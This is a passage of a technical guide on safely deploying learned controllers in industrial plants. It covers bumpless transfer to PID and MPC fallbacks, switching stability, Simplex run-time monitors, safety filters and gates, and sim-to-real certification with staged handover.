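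The PID instruction described in Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* partly solves this problem by freezing the integral term when the output reaches its maximum or minimum. This would stop the fallback's output at 100%, but the valve would still jump from 62% to 100% at the transfer. A fallback on standby therefore also has to follow the real valve position. Measuring that position also protects the loop during normal operation, for example when a valve sticks.

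Returning control to the learned controller requires the same care. Spielberg and colleagues' policy uses its own recent actions as inputs, so after a period on the fallback, it needs the actions that the plant actually received. Otherwise, it will start from an incorrect history.

### Starting an MPC without a jump

An MPC has a state estimate and a record of the last input to set, rather than a single integral term. The estimate combines measurements with the model's response to past inputs. It becomes wrong if the MPC calculates it from its own proposed inputs while another controller is moving the valve. In *How can I Switch between PID and MPC?*, a question on a MathWorks forum, a user reports that the MPC's estimate became so inaccurate after PID took over that they could not switch back.

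MathWorks' *Switch Controller Online and Offline with Bumpless Transfer* simulates an operator taking over from an MPC at time 90 and returning control at time 180. The plant returns smoothly to its set point if the MPC receives the actual input throughout. Otherwise, the MPC's calculated input rises to the limit while the operator is in charge, and returning control to the MPC causes a large jump.

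The last input matters because an MPC plans changes relative to it. Suppose the MPC may move the valve by at most 5 percentage points per step and has the valve recorded at 40% when it is actually at 62%. The highest position it can command is 45%, so its first command closes the valve by at least 17 points despite the 5-point limit.

The optimiser also benefits from a warm start, a first guess close to the solution, usually the previous plan shifted forward by one step. In MathWorks' example, the optimiser can stop while the MPC is on standby, which saves computing time. For a fallback that must act within one control cycle, it is safer to keep solving the problem from the plant's real state and discard the answers. The optimiser then has a recent plan to start from, and engineers find out early if the problem has no solution.

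### When a smooth transfer preserves the harm

Bumpless transfer assumes that the previous controller's last output was reasonable. Herbst (2019), in *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control*, gives detailed instructions for switching to a controller that estimates disturbances, assuming that the plant is steady and at its set point during the switch. He notes that engineers can extend the method to changing conditions. But a fallback may have to take over because the learned controller's output is driving the plant away from its set point.

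Suppose the learned controller has opened the same steam valve to 62%, and the pressure is now 3 units too high. In normal operation, the fallback's integral term is about 46, so the fallback would set the valve to 46 − 6 = 40%. A bumpless transfer sets the integral term to 68 instead, to keep the valve at 62%. The integral term then falls by 0.6 points a minute. The table compares three ways to make the transfer, assuming the error stays at −3.

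| Transfer | Valve after one minute | Time to reach 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Bumpless | 61.4% | about 37 minutes |
| Limited to 5 points a minute | 57% | 5 minutes |
| Immediate | 40% | none |

In practice, the error would change as the valve moved, but the order would probably stay the same. The smooth transfer cancels the fallback's reaction to the error that caused the switch. An immediate transfer corrects the valve fastest but could upset other parts of the plant, and the valve may not be able to move that quickly. Sarhadi warns that demanding faster movement than the actuator can deliver may destabilise the loop.

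A limited rate is often a sensible compromise, but the fallback must keep 40% as its target valve position. If it resets its integral term to match the real valve at every step, as it did on standby, each step becomes another bumpless transfer and the valve stays near 62%. Herbst avoids this in one version of his controller by carrying over to the next step the part of each change that the limit blocked.

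Engineers should therefore choose the type of transfer based on the reason for it. A planned handover at the end of a trial can be bumpless. If the learned controller's output is suspect, the fallback should move to its own calculated output or a tested safe position as fast as the plant can tolerate. Holding the last output is a poor default. When Rosenthal's safety gate blocked a proposal, it kept the last accepted set points, which had sometimes already drifted, and none of the runs examined for recovery returned to specification within the hour.

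### Why switching can destabilise a stable plant

A single switch to a stable fallback eventually brings the plant back, but it may break a limit first. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a proof for replacing an unstable learned controller with an ordinary PID controller. The proof assumes that the PID loop is exponentially stable, which means that a deviation y₀ at the moment of the switch stays below

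m·|y₀|·e^(−αt)

after t minutes, for some positive constants m and α. The constant m can be larger than 1. If m is 3 and moisture is 0.6 points off at the switch, the bound allows it to reach 1.8 points before it settles. To guarantee a limit of 1.5 points, the switch would have to come before the deviation exceeds 0.5.

Repeated switching is more dangerous. Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020) note in *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* that switching between two controllers can destabilise a loop even if each would stabilise it alone. In an invented example, x is the deviation in moisture and y the deviation in steam pressure, both suitably scaled. Each minute, the two controllers change x and y as follows.

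- Fallback: x becomes 0.5x + 2y, and y becomes 0.5y.
- Learned controller: x becomes 0.5x, and y becomes 2x + 0.5y.

The fallback alone halves y every minute, while x may rise at first but then decays. The learned controller does the same with x and y exchanged. If x starts at 1 and y at 0, and the two controllers alternate every minute beginning with the learned one, x is 4.25 after two minutes and about 19 after four. It grows because each switch happens while the temporary rise under one controller is still large, and the other controller then amplifies it.

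The remedy is to switch less often. Dwell time is the minimum time a controller must run before the next switch. The table gives the factor by which deviations eventually grow or shrink per round, in which each controller runs once.

| Minutes with each controller | Factor per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.39 |

A dwell time of four minutes is slightly too short, but five minutes is enough. *Adaptive Control* (2024) presents a general theorem that if every controller gives a stable loop on a linear system, some dwell time keeps the switched system stable. To find one, engineers look for a measure of deviation for each controller that falls at every step while that controller is active. After the dwell time, the next controller's measure must also be below the value at which the old controller's measure started. Standard software can check these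 conditions.

A strict dwell time conflicts with safety if it keeps a failing learned controller in control of the plant. The minimum stay can instead apply only to the fallback. In the example, the plant remains stable if the fallback keeps control for at least six minutes each time, however soon the monitor removes the learned controller. Engineers would have to check this for their own plant, because the minimum stay must be longer when it applies only to the fallback than when it applies to both controllers.

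A more flexible rule sets a minimum average time between switches. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) credits both ideas to Morse and Hespanha. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) explains that, with an average dwell time τ, a period of length T may contain at most N₀ + T/τ switches, where N₀ is a reserve that permits short bursts. In *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024) construct a case in which a minimum stay guarantees stability but an average of the same length does not. Even where the average rule guarantees stability, a burst of switches can do damage. With a reserve of four switches, a deviation in the example above could grow by a factor of about 19 before any longer stay reduced it.

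Fast switching also wears out equipment. In laboratory work, *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) switched between one control policy that swung a pendulum up and another that held it upright. The switch needed careful design to avoid chattering, a rapid alternation that can damage the actuator and destabilise the system.

The theorem in *Adaptive Control* covers linear models, but a neural network is nonlinear, so a dwell time calculated from linear approximations is only a starting point for simulation with the actual learned controller. On a paper machine, the fallback should also stay in control for longer than the dead time. Otherwise, control could return to the learned controller before the sensor registers any effect of the fallback.

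## Deciding during operation when to switch

The run-time monitor must switch to the fallback before the plant reaches a state from which the fallback cannot recover it. But if the monitor switches at every small deviation, the fallback controls the plant most of the time and the plant gains little from the learned controller.

### The Simplex architecture

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has three parts: the learned controller, a trusted controller (here the PID or MPC fallback) and a decision module, or run-time monitor. At every control step, the learned controller proposes an action, and the monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the plant safe after that action. If it could, the monitor sends the action to the plant; otherwise, it switches to the fallback.

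Only the fallback and the monitor need a safety proof. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers do not have to repeat that proof when they change the main controller. The main controller can even be a person. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor and fallback do not replace confidence in the main controller. A retrained plant controller could therefore keep its monitor, but it would still need a new approval.

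### The recoverable region

A plant can be within all its limits when it is already too late for the fallback to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. The monitor therefore has to keep the plant inside the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep it within every safety limit.

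Engineers can find at least part of this region with a Lyapunov function, which gives every state a number V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. V falls while the fallback is in control. If every state with V ≤ c is within the limits and the fallback takes over in one of these states, V stays at or below c, so the plant stays within the limits.

Hobbs and colleagues work through a case with two measurements, a position x and a velocity v, which must both stay between −1 and 1. The input u is an acceleration, also between −1 and 1, and the fallback applies u = −x − v as far as that range allows. The function

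V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v²

falls under this fallback, and every state with V ≤ 1 is within the limits. The table applies it to three states.

| x | v | V | Under the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.82 | recovers |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.03 | x exceeds 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 1.70 | recovers |

All three states are within the limits, but the second cannot be recovered. The third could recover because x is already falling, but V is above 1, so the monitor would reject it. Regions found this way are usually smaller than the true recoverable region, which makes the monitor switch earlier than necessary.

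The learned controller may act only if V ≤ c would still hold one control step later under the worst disturbance the engineers allow for. Suppose the object is at x = 0.7 and v = 0.4, a control step lasts 0.1 time units, and the learned controller proposes u = 0.7. Without a disturbance, V would rise to 0.98 and the action would be allowed. If a disturbance can add 0.03 to the velocity, V can reach 1.01, which exceeds c, so the fallback has to take over. If the fallback cannot keep the plant inside the region against the same disturbances, the region is too large.

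### Larger regions for changing conditions

Some recent work tries to enlarge the region so the learned controller can run for longer. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, show the drawback of a small region. Their delivery robot must stay within 1 m of a planned path. Its fallback is a simple steering rule with a top speed of 0.5 m/s. To find the region, they simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each and kept a set of states from which the robot always returned to the path. The largest deviation in these recoveries was 0.681 m. They subtracted 0.05 m, the farthest the robot can move in one control period, and used the result to set the switching boundary.

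On a square test track, a deliberately undertrained controller strayed up to 2.75 m from the path on its own and up to 0.94 m with the monitor. The monitored deviation stayed within the limit but was well above 0.681 m, because the track had sharper turns than the simulated paths and a region estimated by simulation covers only the conditions simulated.

On that track, the fully trained controller averaged 0.73 m/s without the monitor but broke the 1 m limit. With the monitor, it averaged 0.492 m/s, practically the same as the fallback's 0.490 m/s.

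In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues compute a separate region for each range of path curvature before the robot operates. During operation, the monitor estimates which curvatures the robot may meet while it recovers and accepts only states that lie in all the corresponding regions. A single region covering every curvature would be smaller, because it would have to allow for bends far from the robot. A paper mill could do the same with grades of paper, provided the monitor knows which grade is running and no grade change is due during the recovery.

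They also use two fallbacks, one that can recover from more states and one that recovers faster. The learned controller may continue as long as either fallback could rescue the robot. In 1,000 simulated runs for each set-up, the monitor switched at an average deviation of about 0.4 m with one fallback and 0.44 m with both, a modest gain. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) also proposes several backup controllers, each for a different sampling period, and a rule that chooses among them based on the plant's state and the available computing resources.

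In those 1,000-run tests, which used the same equations as the region, looking one step ahead kept the robot within 1 m. With the same one-step prediction, the real robot strayed by up to 11.4 m after the researchers injected faults into the main controller. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip. With predictions 10 steps ahead, the robot stayed within the limit with one fallback but exceeded it in 3 of 43 interventions with both. With 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, it stayed within the limit in all 70 interventions. If the interventions were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 4%.

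### When no measurement comes early enough

Because a paper machine has dead time, the monitor must use recent steam changes as well as the current moisture reading to check whether the plant is recoverable. A monitor that uses only measured moisture can trigger the switch too late, however it is set.

Suppose moisture is on target, 1.5 points below its limit, when the learned controller lets it start drifting up by 0.3 points a minute. The monitor needs two minutes to tell the drift from noise, the switch takes one minute, and the fallback's steam changes take another three to affect the moisture. In these six minutes, moisture rises by 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 points and ends 0.3 points above its limit.

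This result assumes that the monitor reacts as soon as the drift begins. If it waits until moisture is 0.5 points off target, the peak deviation is 2.3 points. Even with an immediate reaction, the peak exceeds the limit by 0.3 points, so no trigger on the measured value is early enough and the engineers have to change something else.

| Change | Rise before the fallback takes effect | Distance to the limit | Margin left |
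|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 points | 1.5 points | −0.3 |
| Watch the steam command and save the two minutes of detection | 1.2 points | 1.5 points | 0.3 |
| Restrict the learned controller so that moisture drifts by at most 0.2 points a minute | 1.2 points | 1.5 points | 0.3 |
| Lower the moisture target by 0.5 points | 1.8 points | 2.0 points | 0.2 |

Each remedy has a drawback. The steam command reveals drift that the learned controller causes but may not reveal drift from wetter stock. A restricted controller also responds more slowly to real disturbances. On the machine that makes 1,000 tons a day, lowering the target by half a point requires 1,825 more tons of raw material a year, which could easily cancel the benefit of the learned controller.

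### What can trigger a switch

The simplest trigger is a limit on a measured value, such as the one the heating network in Darmstadt uses on its storage temperature. Operators can easily understand and test such a limit. It suits processes that change slowly compared with the time needed to correct them, such as a large heat store, but not the moisture loop in the timing example.

The monitor can act earlier if it predicts where the plant is heading. Hobbs and colleagues describe a version that needs no formula for the whole recoverable region. At each step, the monitor simulates the fallback from the predicted next state. It checks that the plant stays within its limits and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as steady operation near the target. This check would accept the third state in the table above, which the Lyapunov function excluded. Engineers can also update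 the model without computing a new region.

The simulation has to run well past the process delay, but the longer it runs, the more measurement noise and model errors affect the result. It also checks the plant only at separate moments, so it can miss a brief violation between them.

A third kind of trigger reacts to unfamiliar inputs, described earlier as abstention in operation. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that a learned component report an "unknown" or degraded status when its uncertainty is too high or its operating assumptions no longer hold. For example, if the deployment contract for a paper machine covers delays of up to five minutes, an estimated delay of seven minutes would be a reason to hand over to the fallback.

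Checking each sensor separately against its tested range gives many false alarms. If each of 18 sensors were outside its range 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would be outside about 17% of the time. Separate checks also miss unusual combinations of readings. High steam pressure and a wet sheet may each be normal, but both together could mean that a dryer is fouled or a sensor has failed. Even an accurate check of whether conditions resemble those tested does not establish safety, because an approved controller can fail in conditions that its tests covered.

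The last kind of trigger adds up poor performance over time. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* uses it to protect a loop while a learning program tries new PID gains. The researchers first run a cautious, stable set of gains and record its total tracking error as a benchmark. During each later trial, a supervisor adds up the tracking error and restores the original gains as soon as the total exceeds the benchmark. The researchers tested the method on a simulated process with dead time.

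This trigger can detect a controller that performs badly without breaking a limit. Suppose the fallback is off by 0.3 points on average, which adds up to 144 point-minutes over an eight-hour run. A learned controller that is always off by 0.6 points reaches that total after four hours, but it would not set off an alarm with a 1.5-point threshold.

The same trigger is far too slow to prevent a limit violation. If the learned controller is on target until moisture starts drifting by 0.3 points a minute, the accumulated error after t minutes of drift is 0.15t². It reaches the trigger level of 144 after 31 minutes, when moisture is 9.3 points off target. Comparing errors over ten minutes instead of eight hours would trigger a switch after about four and a half minutes, when moisture is 1.3 points off, but the fallback would need another four minutes to take effect. Accumulated error is therefore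 better suited to prompting a review of the approval than to triggering an emergency switch.

A plant can combine these triggers and switch when any of them fires, but the false alarms add up. Four triggers that each give one false alarm per 100 hours would together interrupt the learned controller about once a day.

### Changing an action instead of switching

A safety filter corrects the learned controller's action instead of replacing the controller. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes a filter that passes the proposed action through unaltered unless safety requires a change. When a change is necessary, a minimal filter solves

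minimise (u − u_learned)², subject to V ≤ c in the worst-case next state.

In the example with position and velocity, the filter would reduce the proposed input from 0.7 to about 0.6, while the fallback would apply −1, the strongest possible push in the opposite direction. The filter therefore interferes much less with a good controller that occasionally goes slightly too far.

But the filter leaves the learned controller in control. If a faulty sensor makes that controller push constantly towards the limit, the filter may hold the plant at the edge of the recoverable region, whereas a fallback would bring it back towards the target. Jäger and colleagues also object that small fluctuations near the edge can turn the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out actuators, and that the optimisation, as with MPC, may have no solution or finish too late.

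They are also sceptical of blending, which sends the plant a weighted average of the two controllers' actions, with more weight on the fallback near the limits. The two actions can cancel out. If the learned controller proposes +1 and the fallback −1, equal weights give zero, and a plant drifting towards a limit keeps drifting.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the learned system revise a proposal that breaks a safety constraint. The safety layer sends the learned system the constraint and checks the new proposal. If the proposal passes, the system uses it. Otherwise, the safety layer applies its own safe action. They prove that the chosen action is always safe if the check never passes an unsafe action and a safe action is always available. They apply this method to obstacle detection in vehicles. An ordinary neural-network controller has no input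 for such a constraint, so engineers would have to design one that can use it, and there may be no time for a second proposal on a fast loop.

### A look-ahead gate on a distillation column

The simulated distillation column used earlier to compare PID and MPC also provides a detailed test of predicted trajectories. In this study, a single-author preprint, Rosenthal places a safety gate between a language model and the MPC. Every five minutes, the language model proposes purity targets for the top and bottom products. The gate runs a copy of the simulated column 30 minutes ahead from its current state under the proposed targets, with the feed held constant. It then checks nine constraints covering the purity of both products, the liquid levels at the top and bottom of the column, physically possible compositions and flows, and actuator range.

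If the simulated column breaks any constraint, or the simulation fails, the gate blocks the proposal and keeps the last accepted targets. It records how far the column was from each of the nine limits, so an engineer can later reconstruct every decision. Because the gate does not switch to PID, the results are evidence about a look-ahead trigger and only indirect evidence about switching from a learned controller to a fallback.

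In 200 runs, the gate checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590.

| Result of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| The operator's specified targets replaced a worse proposal | 318 |
| No effect, because the proposal and its replacement were both the specified targets | 221 |
| The run ended, because there was no earlier accepted target to use | 51 |

Of the 590 blocks, 534 came from a top-product target placed exactly on its safety limit. More than 260 of the 318 useful blocks must be among these 534. The gate therefore often stopped a bad proposal because purity was slightly over the limit, without detecting what was wrong with the proposal. These blocks could still improve the outcome. After a 20% drop in feed at the normal operating point, the gate blocked 11 of the 12 proposals in each run, and the median error fell from 0.198 to 0.061 because the language model then had little influence on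 the column.

The same overlap made one operating point unusable. All 50 runs there ended at the first proposal, which was the specification itself, because the MPC briefly overshot the limit by about 0.0005. Without the gate, the language model had behaved well at that operating point.

The gate's best result comes from one operating point, with high feed flow and a further 20% increase during the run. In 6 of 10 runs without the gate, the language model treated the disturbed purity as the new goal and moved its targets to follow it. The gate reduced the worst-case error from 11.46 to 0.774, still about twice the error of roughly 0.38 for the MPC with fixed targets over a wider set of tests. Adding one instruction to the language model's prompt worked better than the gate. The model then kept to the specification in all ten runs, with a largest error of 0.126.

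The gate let slow early drift through because each of the first proposals moved the targets only slightly, and the simulated column stayed within all nine constraints for 30 minutes. The danger came from the whole sequence of proposals, which the gate never simulated, so the targets it fell back on had drifted too. In an earlier set of tests, 7 of 48 blocks stopped the language model from returning to the specification, but this did not happen in the later runs.

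A longer look-ahead might not solve this problem, because small steps that are each acceptable can still add up to a large drift. Limiting the total distance between the proposed targets and the operator's specification would stop the drift directly. A learned controller that sends set points to PID loops needs the same limit.

Rosenthal reports that the gate caught 100% of constraint violations but warns against reading this as a success rate, because the gate's own simulation decided what counted as a violation. That simulation was also an exact copy of the simulated column, whereas its predictions for a real column would contain model errors.

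### Returning control to the learned controller

Once the fallback has stabilised the plant, the monitor needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the plant is back in the safe set, from latched systems, which keep the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds. The Darmstadt network is unlatched.

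Without a separate condition for returning to the learned controller, noise alone can cause repeated switching. Suppose the monitor removes the learned controller at a moisture error of 0.9 points and the readings have a standard deviation of 0.1. When the true error is 0.9, about half the readings are above the threshold and half below. Hysteresis avoids this by using a stricter threshold for the return, so if the error first has to fall to 0.3 points, ordinary noise will not reverse the decision.

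In their 2026 experiments, Jäger and colleagues return control to the learned controller when V falls to a fraction α of the limit c. They tried α = 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 in simulation and found no systematic difference, probably because their fallback could recover from a region much larger than V ≤ c. They argue that this rule makes a fixed waiting time unnecessary. That seems too optimistic for an unproven controller, since V is known to fall only while the fallback runs. The learned controller could raise V again immediately and start another round of switching.

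A waiting time deals with this more directly. Jäger and colleagues (2025) keep the fallback in control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery in their simulations. They name this cautious choice as one reason for the robot's low average speed. On a paper machine, where the wait must also exceed the dead time, a sensible rule might require the error to stay below 0.3 points for 20 minutes.

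Neither hysteresis nor waiting removes the cause of the switch to the fallback. If the learned controller acted on a faulty sensor reading, it will make the same mistake when it returns. Automatic return is reasonable after a known disturbance that has ended, such as a short interruption in steam supply. If the monitor detected unfamiliar inputs or the cause is unknown, an operator should have to approve the return. The operator needs to see which trigger fired, what action the learned controller was attempting and what it would do now. The system can display the controller's current proposals without sending them to the valves.

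There should also be a limit on how often control may return to the learned controller, even with consent. A mill that runs continuously completes 21 eight-hour runs a week. If the approved controller's true failure rate is at most 5% per run, and the monitor intervenes only in runs that would otherwise fail, the probability of four or more runs with an intervention in one week is at most about 2%. After such a week, the fallback should stay in control until engineers determine whether the monitor is too sensitive or the approval was wrong.

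## Checking the certificate and the switch against the real plant

A certificate from simulation describes how controllers perform in the simulator, under the contract's mix of scenarios. Suppose a controller fails in 2% of simulated runs and passes in another 4% that would break a limit on the real plant. It could then fail in 6% of real runs. A million more simulated runs would measure the 2% more precisely but would not detect the 4%. Jang and colleagues call their guarantees "simulator-relative" and recommend combining them with checks of the twin, regular recalibration and a period of shadow running.

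### When conditions drift away from the contract

Jang and colleagues also measured what happens when a controller's operating conditions differ from those in its contract.

| Condition | Unsafe share of approved controllers |
|---|---|
| Contract matches | 4.4% |
| 10% shift | 7.2% |
| 30% shift | 19.4% |
| 30% shift, with rolling recalibration | 9.2% |
| Transfer to a different kind of plant | 12 to 15% |

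They do not define a 10% shift, but it could mean that the share of stress scenarios rises by 10 percentage points. A controller that fails in a tenth of stress scenarios and never in normal operation has an overall failure rate of 3% when stress scenarios make up 30% of the total, 4% when they make up 40%, and 6% when they make up 60%. Many controllers would therefore remain safe after a small shift but become unsafe after a large one, which may be why false approvals rise faster beyond 10%.

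Rolling recalibration replaces old calibration cases with recent ones. Relabelling every calibration controller would take many new runs, but engineers can reuse the stored runs if only the mix of conditions has changed. If the share of stress runs doubles from 30% to 60%, each stored stress run counts twice and each normal run counts 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, times. The failure rate of a controller with 15 failures in 150 stress runs and none in 350 normal runs then rises from 3% to 6%, and its label changes to "unsafe". Reweighting cannot account for conditions that the old contract left out. Engineers also have to recheck approved controllers, because a new margin affects only later decisions.

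Successive runs that resemble each other cause a different problem. On a paper machine, they may share a batch of pulp and the same worn parts. If each batch lasts for ten runs that all turn out alike, 500 runs provide only about 50 independent observations. Block methods group neighbouring runs and treat each group as one case. On time-correlated data, these methods lowered the unsafe share in Jang and colleagues' tests from 8.2% to 6.1%, still above the original 4.4%.

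### How engineers test a simulator

Jang and colleagues' checks of distributions, autocorrelation and step responses each detect a different kind of error in a twin.

A distribution shows how often moisture takes each value, but not the order of the readings. Autocorrelation measures how closely a reading resembles earlier ones. In Spielberg and colleagues' one-line model of a paper machine, where 60% of a deviation remains after a minute, random deviations five minutes apart have a correlation of 0.08. A twin in which 90% remained could have the same distribution, but its five-minute correlation would be 0.59 because disturbances would last much longer than on the machine.

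In a step test, engineers suddenly change the steam and record when moisture starts to change and by how much. Ordinary production records can mislead because a PID controller adds steam when the sheet is wet. High steam and wet paper therefore occur together, and a model fitted carelessly to those records may predict that more steam makes the paper wetter. A step test avoids this error because the change in steam is not a response to moisture.

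Jang and colleagues do not report how closely their twin matched the records. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026), which concerns computer networks, sets a tolerance for each metric and defines which runs to exclude before testing. It then runs the same test on the twin and the real system at the same time. Without a prior exclusion rule, a mill could discard production runs with sheet breaks afterwards and so remove the failures that its twin should reproduce.

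A stricter test restarts the twin from recorded plant states and compares what it does next with what the plant did. *Subtrace-Conditional Validation of Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (2026) calls this conditional validation, as opposed to marginal validation of the overall output. A twin that produced the right number of wet minutes, but at the wrong times, could pass the marginal test and fail the conditional one.

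Engineers can also allow for the simulator's remaining error. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the gap between model and system separately for each state and action. If simulated moisture could be wrong by 0.2 points, engineers could count every run that comes within 0.2 points of the limit as a failure. The bounds hold only with a stated probability. With 18 variables and a 0.5% chance of error for each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 9%.

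### Why normal operation says little about rare failures

If a kind of upset occurs once in 200 runs, 50 production runs have a 78% chance of containing none. The twin could then match all 50 and still misrepresent that upset. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) assumes that a working system yields only data from normal operation, since operators cannot experiment on it. Under that assumption, conclusions about other conditions are extrapolations.

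The records also don't show the effects of actions that the existing controller never took. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) points out that a simulator can predict every observed outcome perfectly and still be wrong about untried actions. If the PID controller has never opened the steam valve beyond 70%, the records cannot confirm the twin's prediction for 90%, a position the learned controller may choose.

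Simulators trained on data can also predict success for actions that fail, a weakness that *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) investigates in robotics. One of its tests pairs an action that succeeded with one that failed, and checks whether the model's prediction for the failed action looks more like the recorded success than the recorded failure. A mill could similarly replay its recorded upsets in the twin and check whether the simulated machine also breaks its limits.

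Many plants have no detailed simulator for testing. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) say in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* that such simulators are expensive to build and maintain and will be unavailable for most processes. They prefer to train controllers on historical data.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

A small number of real runs can correct a large simulation study. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run the same scenarios on a real robot and in simulation, then calculate

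real rate ≈ simulated rate + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired runs.

Suppose a controller fails in 3% of simulated runs. In 60 paired runs, the twin predicts two failures and the plant has four. Adding the correction of 2/60, or 3.3 percentage points, gives an estimated plant failure rate of 6.3%. A confidence interval around this estimate accounts for the small number of pairs.

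In tests with a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, this method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% when the average correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and by over 20% when it was 0.59, but it saved no trials when the correlation was near zero. *Sim2Val* (2025) tries to raise the correlation by learning to predict the real result from simulated measurements and features of the scenario.

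Rare failures make the pairing harder. If the plant and the twin each fail in 4% of runs, the correction varies less than the real results alone only if the twin also fails in more than about half of the runs where the plant fails. A twin can therefore have the right failure rate and still not reduce the number of real runs needed. The mill would also have to reproduce each real run's pulp and disturbances in the twin.

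In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) use a bank of simulators, without pairing, to choose bets on the next real result. Simulators that predict a result well get more weight in the next bet, but only real results change the stake. Bad simulators therefore make the certificate less precise but not invalid. In synthetic and robot tests with at most 30 real results, the intervals were about 32% narrower than those of other methods, but with at most ten they were only 10% narrower.

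If the guarantee has to hold for any simulator, certifying a 5% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 59 clean real runs, about 20 days on the paper machine, however good the simulated results are. The betting test described earlier needed 73, so better bets could save at most 14 runs.

Both methods also require the new controller to run the plant before the certificate exists. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) instead tests each simulator-trained candidate on data from a safe controller already in operation. The test combines importance sampling and betting, both described earlier, to bound the candidate's expected cost. It also caps the importance weights, which can make a dangerous candidate look safer than it is. Engineers can check for this by averaging the capped weights. The average should be 1, and a lower value means the cap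 has removed some of the evidence.

The method stayed within its safety limits on three benchmarks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. However, the "production" plants in these tests were also simulations, and the data budgets were 1 million to 10 million steps, or about 2 to 19 years of operation at one step a minute. Like the log-based methods described earlier, the method does not work with a deterministic PID controller. It also assumes independent runs and unchanging plant dynamics.

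### Handing over control in stages

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, recommends offline tests, simulator stress tests and replay on a digital twin before shadow running and a limited release. Full deployment comes only after tests of monitoring and rollback. A process plant can add a stage in which the controller advises operators. The table applies these stages to the paper machine, with illustrative durations and thresholds.

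| Stage | What the learned controller does | Evidence to collect | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Computes actions that the plant does not use | Late answers, unfamiliar inputs, impossible commands, errors in the twin's predictions | Four weeks covering every grade, with no unexplained command and the twin within its tolerances |
| Advice to operators | Proposes actions that an operator may enter | Reasons for refusals, moisture after accepted proposals | Engineers have resolved every safety objection, and moisture responds as the twin predicted |
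| Limited authority | Adjusts steam within a narrow band around the fallback's value, for one grade | Limit violations, switches, time to recover | 59 runs without a failure, and all switch tests passed |
| Full closed loop | Uses the whole range named in the approval | Failed runs, interventions, changes in the twin's errors | The certificate expires, or repeated failures trigger a review |

Operators will probably accept the controller's sensible proposals and refuse strange ones. Good results from accepted proposals therefore overstate how well the controller would perform alone, so the refusals need as much study as the acceptances.

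Some plants already have the controls needed to limit a learned controller's authority. ABB's *800xA APC* describes an MPC that normally sends set points to PID loops and that operators can switch to manual mode. A learned controller could use the same arrangement, with its set points restricted to a band narrow enough that the fallback can recover from any of them.

The 59 clean runs apply only to that band. The count must restart at full authority, because a controller may handle small steam changes well and large ones badly. Twenty days of production will also include few of the stress scenarios in the contract, so these runs mainly confirm that normal operation is safe. After any failure, the controller should return to an earlier stage while engineers find the cause.

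### What shadow running cannot show

During shadow running, the learned controller's actions never affect the plant, so nobody sees how it would respond to their effects. In a simplified paper machine, suppose a moisture deviation persists until steam removes it. Each minute, the controller corrects a fixed share of the deviation it reads, but the reading is two minutes old. The deviation dies away if that share is 50%, but at 70% the controller overshoots further each time.

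Shadow running would hardly distinguish the two controllers. While the existing controller keeps moisture within 0.2 points of target, one of them proposes corrections of at most 0.10 points and the other at most 0.14. Both look reasonable, and a year of shadow running would not reveal the instability.

Shadow running hides lasting errors in the same way. Durkin and colleagues found that controllers trained on historical data for a simulated chemical reactor could settle away from their set points. In shadow running, the plant's PID controller would remove such an offset, so engineers would not see it. They can restart the twin from recorded states and let the learned controller run it for an hour. That restores the feedback, but the result is only as reliable as the twin.

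Shadow running is still useful for finding wrong units, missing signals and outputs that arrive too late. Differences from the PID controller's output are harder to interpret, because they may be mistakes or the improvement the mill wants.

### Testing the switch with deliberate faults

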